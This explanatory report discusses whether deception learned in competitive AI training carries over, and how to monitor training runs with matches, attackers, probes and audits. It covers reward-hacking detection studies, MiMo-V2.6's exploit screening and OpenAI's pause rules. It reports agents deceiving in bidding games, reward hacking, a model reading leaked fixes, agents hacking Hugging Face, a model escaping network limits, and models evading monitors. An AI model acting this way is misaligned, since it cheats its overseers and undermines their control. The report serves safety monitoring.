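An agent that learns to deceive in a game might also deceive users in ordinary work, or it might learn only that deception works in that game. Ying and colleagues provide some evidence that what agents learn carries over to new scenarios. They let agents adapt in one bidding scenario and tested them in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every new bid when guided towards deception, while Qwen won only 67% when guided towards honesty. If each scenario counts once, Qwen's results differ by three bids, which could easily be due to chance. The new scenarios were also competitions for contracts, and the agents kept their rewritten instructions. The results therefore do not show that deception spreads to tasks where the agent is not competing.

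Shi and colleagues' results are evidence against a general tendency to deceive, since the same model could break almost none of its announcements in one game and most in another. But their models had not been trained on any of the games, and competitive training might still create such a tendency.

There is indirect evidence that a habit of misleading others in games could carry over to other tasks. In the SPIRAL study, some reasoning habits from games also appeared in mathematics, though to different degrees. But competition does not always reward deception. CICERO's more deceptive versions played poorly, and equivocation had no clear benefit in Among Us, so a model trained to win such games might learn to deceive less.

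None of these studies trained a language model's weights in a game that rewards deception and then tested its honesty elsewhere. To do this, researchers could train copies of one model on two versions of a negotiation game. In one version, agents could lie about their private information, while in the other, a program would check every claim. The researchers would then give both groups ordinary tasks in which a false report would earn a higher score, and record what each model had seen. If the models that could lie in the game lied more often on these tasks across several training runs, that would be good evidence that the deception had carried over. The tasks would have to avoid the game's wording, because otherwise the models might treat them as another round.

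## What should be monitored during a training run?

Competing agents can pick up a behaviour partway through a run, then drop it before the end or build later strategies on it. A test of the finished system would miss a behaviour the agents had dropped, and would find an entrenched one only after the developer had paid for the whole run. Gong and colleagues similarly write that evaluators of self-improving AI systems have to examine the intermediate states as well as the last one to identify harm that builds up over many updates.

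A reasonable plan for monitoring a competitive run combines matches against fixed opponents and newly trained attackers, behavioural statistics, probes of the network and audits of sampled games, because no single check is enough.

### Matches and fresh attackers

Matches against frozen older checkpoints show whether an agent has forgotten how to beat strategies it once handled, or is cycling through the same strategies. A rating based only on matches against the previous checkpoint can miss both problems. Matches against outside opponents, such as agents trained from a different random seed or a rule-based program, show whether the agent's progress extends beyond the training population. Developers should not use these opponents for training or for choosing which checkpoint to keep, or the agents will gradually specialise in beating them.

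Matches don't reveal skills that have no effect on the results or weaknesses that none of the chosen opponents exploits. The compute they require depends mainly on the number of pairings. A run with 80 checkpoints has 3,160 possible pairs, or about 1.26 million games at 400 games per pair. Matching each checkpoint against at most ten older ones cuts this to fewer than 800 pairs, but may miss a cycle that runs through the checkpoints left out.

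To find weaknesses that no existing opponent exploits, developers can freeze a checkpoint and train a new attacker against it. Repeating this at intervals shows whether the agent is becoming harder to exploit, as the Liar's Poker agent Solly did. Each attacker should be trained from scratch, with the same amount of training, because an old attacker may fail against the new checkpoint while a different attack works. Old attackers are worth keeping because a few matches against them take little compute and show whether an old weakness has returned.

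A failed attack doesn't show that an agent is safe. This check also takes the most compute of the five, because each attacker needs its own training run and developers need several attackers per checkpoint to allow for luck.

### Behavioural statistics and concept probes

Behavioral statistics, such as how often agents use each action or how far they move objects, are easy to collect because the simulator already has the data. They can reveal a new strategy that leaves the win rate unchanged. However, they work best for strategies that someone has already thought of. In hide-and-seek, for example, box surfing barely showed up in the movement statistics.

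One statistic that requires no such guess is how improbable an older checkpoint finds the new checkpoint's actions. For $n$ actions $a_k$ that the new policy takes after observations $o_k$, the average is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid o_k)}.$$

If the old checkpoint took an action 1% of the time in some situation and the new one takes it 50% of the time, each such action adds log 50, or about 3.9. Reviewers can use high values to choose which games to watch first, but not to tell what has changed.

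The threshold for a sudden-change alarm should take into account the number of comparisons. Suppose a team compares 50 statistics at each of 80 checkpoints, which makes 4,000 comparisons. If the statistics vary normally, an alarm at three standard deviations would go off about 11 times by chance, while one at four would probably not go off at all. The stricter alarm will miss smaller changes. Both will miss slow drift if the team compares each checkpoint only with the one before, so the team should also compare each checkpoint with a much older one.

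Concept probes are simple models, usually linear, that use the network's activations to predict a quantity people understand, such as whether a king is in danger in chess. Researchers fit the probe on some positions and test it on others. If the probe becomes accurate on the test positions as the network trains, the network has started to represent the concept in a form that a simple model can read.

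In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed each layer of AlphaZero at successive training checkpoints to chart when and where in the network each concept appeared. They used the chess engine Stockfish to label many of the concepts. Probes can also show that a network has lost a concept, as the object-counting classifier did for the later hide-and-seek agents.

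A successful probe doesn't prove that the agent uses the concept when choosing moves. A concept can also affect play before a probe can detect it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) found that in Hex, AlphaZero's tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. Probing also requires someone to name the concept first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this limitation in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* by extracting unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero's network. Four grandmasters who studied examples of these concepts became better at solving positions that involved them. This is promising, but it takes far more work than running a ready-made probe, where most of the work is labelling the positions.

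OpenAI now uses a related method to flag problems as they occur. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run the model rather than update it). OpenAI does not say in the article how many problems the classifiers miss, and the evidence on deception detectors is reason for caution.

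### Finding when a behaviour began

Auditing sampled games is the best way to find behaviour that nobody has thought to measure, but it can miss behaviour that is rare or looks normal in a single game. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well automated auditors can find the start of reward hacking from the records of training runs that had no opponents.

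Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions or answer health questions, using another model to score its answers. In each run they added a hidden bonus for one superficial feature, such as certain words, a reassuring closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed format. This let them separate the score for quality from the bonus. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus was noticeably raising the average score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. Across the six runs, that step ranged from 68 to 478.

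None of the auditors could see the bonus. A fixed monitor read three prompts and their answers, along with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. A second version also received the total scores. A specialised agent had the prompts, answers, total scores and scoring criteria for the whole run. It could choose which steps to inspect, run calculations and compare early answers with late ones. Wang and colleagues also gave the same records to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which they ran with four different models.

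| Auditor | Runs in which it found hacking | Total error in the onset | Largest error | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent (best version) | 6 of 6 | 120 steps | 82 steps | about $0.05 |
| General coding agent (four models) | 6 of 6 | 198–420 steps | 104–302 steps | $0.06–1.56 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 steps | 146 steps | less than $0.01 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw the scores | 3 of 6 | 300 steps | 188 steps | less than $0.01 |

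The specialised agent was within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs. It was off by 82 steps in the run with the fixed format, where the behaviour emerged so gradually that the reference date could move by 142 steps depending on the thresholds. The fixed monitors missed the tricks in all three health runs. A likely reason is that an answer that ends by inviting further questions looks normal until someone notices that nearly all the answers now end that way. A small sample probably doesn't explain the misses, because the tricks became common after the onset.

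These results are encouraging, but they come from only six runs. The model was hacking in all six, so they don't show how often the specialised agent would raise a false alarm in a run without hacking. The agent also had later answers available for comparison, so it might have recognised the behaviour much later if it had been monitoring live. It didn't always identify the behaviour correctly. In the run that rewarded reassuring closings, it dated the behaviour only seven steps late but described it as padding with commentary.

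Wang and colleagues also found a clue to which tricks a model will learn first. They compared the odds of finding each feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The three features about equally common in both had onsets by step 116, while the three that were rarer in successful answers had onsets at step 301 or later. If this pattern holds more widely, auditors should start with suspected shortcuts that often accompany good results. For a known exploit, they could also use SimHack's simulations to help decide when to look most closely.

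In competitive training, it may be harder to define when a behavior began, because an agent can abandon a trick once opponents learn to counter it, then return to it later. An auditor who finds the trick at the end of a run and searches backwards could mistake its return for its first appearance. Scanning the whole run coarsely before searching any part in detail would reduce this risk.

### Screening and audits in MiMo-V2.6

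Xiaomi's October 2026 account of training its language model *MiMo-V2.6* gives an example of screening and audits in a large run, though this was not competitive training either. In early experiments on repairing software, the model sometimes looked up the published fix instead of working one out. In one case, it installed a newer release of the program it was meant to repair and read the corrected code.

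Before the main run, Xiaomi removed leftover files and later versions of the code that could reveal solutions, and restricted network access. A "hack agent" then searched the environments for remaining exploits. It found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses. Xiaomi repeated the searches and repairs until the agent could find no successful exploit in any environment.

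During the run, Xiaomi regularly audited records of the model's attempts. On most coding tasks, another model also compared attempts at the same problem and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%.

This figure is self-reported and counts only the hacks that Xiaomi's system detected. If the system caught half of them, the true share could have been almost 4%. The grading model also compared attempts only on problems where some had passed and some had failed, so it would not have examined a problem on which every attempt cheated successfully. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so if the 2% refers to all of them, up to 500 per step could have been confirmed hacks. Rewarding a model for passing a monitor can also teach it to hide the behaviour that the monitor is meant to detect.

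Still, the account reports that grading took 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement-learning budget, or about $330,000. Most of that work would have been needed anyway, because the grading model also ranked successful solutions by quality.

### An illustrative schedule

The following hypothetical schedule shows how the five checks might fit together. Suppose a self-play run in a two-player game lasts 20 days, uses 1,000 GPU-hours a day and saves a checkpoint every six hours, for a total of 80. Playing 1,000 games takes one GPU-hour.

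| Check | When | What the team does | GPU-hours in total | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | every checkpoint | 400 games against each of 3 outsiders and up to 10 older checkpoints | about 400 | 2% |
| Fresh attackers | every two days | train 3 attackers for 40 GPU-hours each | 1,200 | 6% |
| Statistics | every checkpoint | compare 50 measures with the previous checkpoint and one from two days earlier | 20 | 0.1% |
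| Concept probes | every checkpoint | test 10 concepts on the same set of positions | 40 | 0.2% |
| Audits | every checkpoint | a language model reads 200 games, and people watch 20 of them | 160 | 0.8% |

The checks add about 9% to the compute. At five minutes a game, people would also spend about 133 hours watching. With 400 games per opponent, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points, so the checks can detect serious forgetting but not a small decline.

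Half of the 200 audited games are chosen at random, and the other half are the games in which an older checkpoint assigns the lowest probability to the new checkpoint's actions. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of games has a 63% chance of appearing in one random sample of 100 and a 98% chance of appearing in at least one of the four samples taken in a day, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

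If an alarm goes off, the team trains an attacker immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled one, audits more games from the checkpoints on either side of the change, and tries to reproduce the behaviour from a saved copy. A team with less money could train attackers less often, but it should keep the random audits, since they are cheap and don't depend on guessing what might go wrong.

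### What developers and the law require during training

Developers' policies have long provided for some testing during training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three such policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They typically scheduled evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for systems at its "Critical" level, meaning systems that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm.

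OpenAI proposed stricter rules in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Under the proposal, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea from deployment to training but calls it an "aspirational north star", so these are early guidelines and not yet a fixed standard.

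The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the guidelines. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. They should keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions and use checkpoints from the run to test the sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning.

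By 18 November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, OpenAI also tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

The law appears to require less than this. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. The framework's risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The EU code, which developers sign voluntarily, does cover development. It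 asks developers to run lighter evaluations at set points, which they can define by training compute. These rules concern general-purpose models, so a program that only plays Stratego would fall outside them.

### Who should be able to stop a run

A team can usually resume a paused run from its last checkpoint, but it may not be able to undo harm that an agent has caused outside its sandbox. Pausing should therefore require less evidence than resuming. OpenAI's rule for serious alerts follows this principle. Help Net Security reports that when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

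It must also be possible to stop a training run when nobody is watching it. OpenAI's guidelines call for an automatic pause if no one acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch. On 20 September, a model in training got round its network restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

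The response to a problem, and the evidence needed to resume after a pause, should depend on what went wrong. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. In a competitive run, if the win rate against older checkpoints falls, the developer should change the mix of opponents without halting training. If an attacker finds a serious weakness, training can continue, but the developer shouldn't release the agent. An environment exploit is a good reason to pause and repair the simulator. The team may also have to restore the whole population from checkpoints saved before the exploit began, since the opponents may have learned strategies that are useful only against it. If an agent tries to leave the sandbox, the developer is justified in stopping the run immediately, even before anyone knows why it happened.

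The person leading a run will know it best but also has the most to lose from a delay. OpenAI's guidelines therefore give a veto to each of several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. According to IT之家, the guidelines also hold a run's managers accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes are safer than a majority vote if the managers judge independently, but the advantage is smaller if they all rely on the same monitoring report. All of them work for the developer, so they share its interest in keeping up with competitors. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, but it is not an outside check either.

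OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company now proposes common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability threshold. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce these standards and what role governments would play.

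It proposes basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could also miss much of what a model learns by competing, because a model can become better at bargaining or bluffing without becoming better at predicting text.
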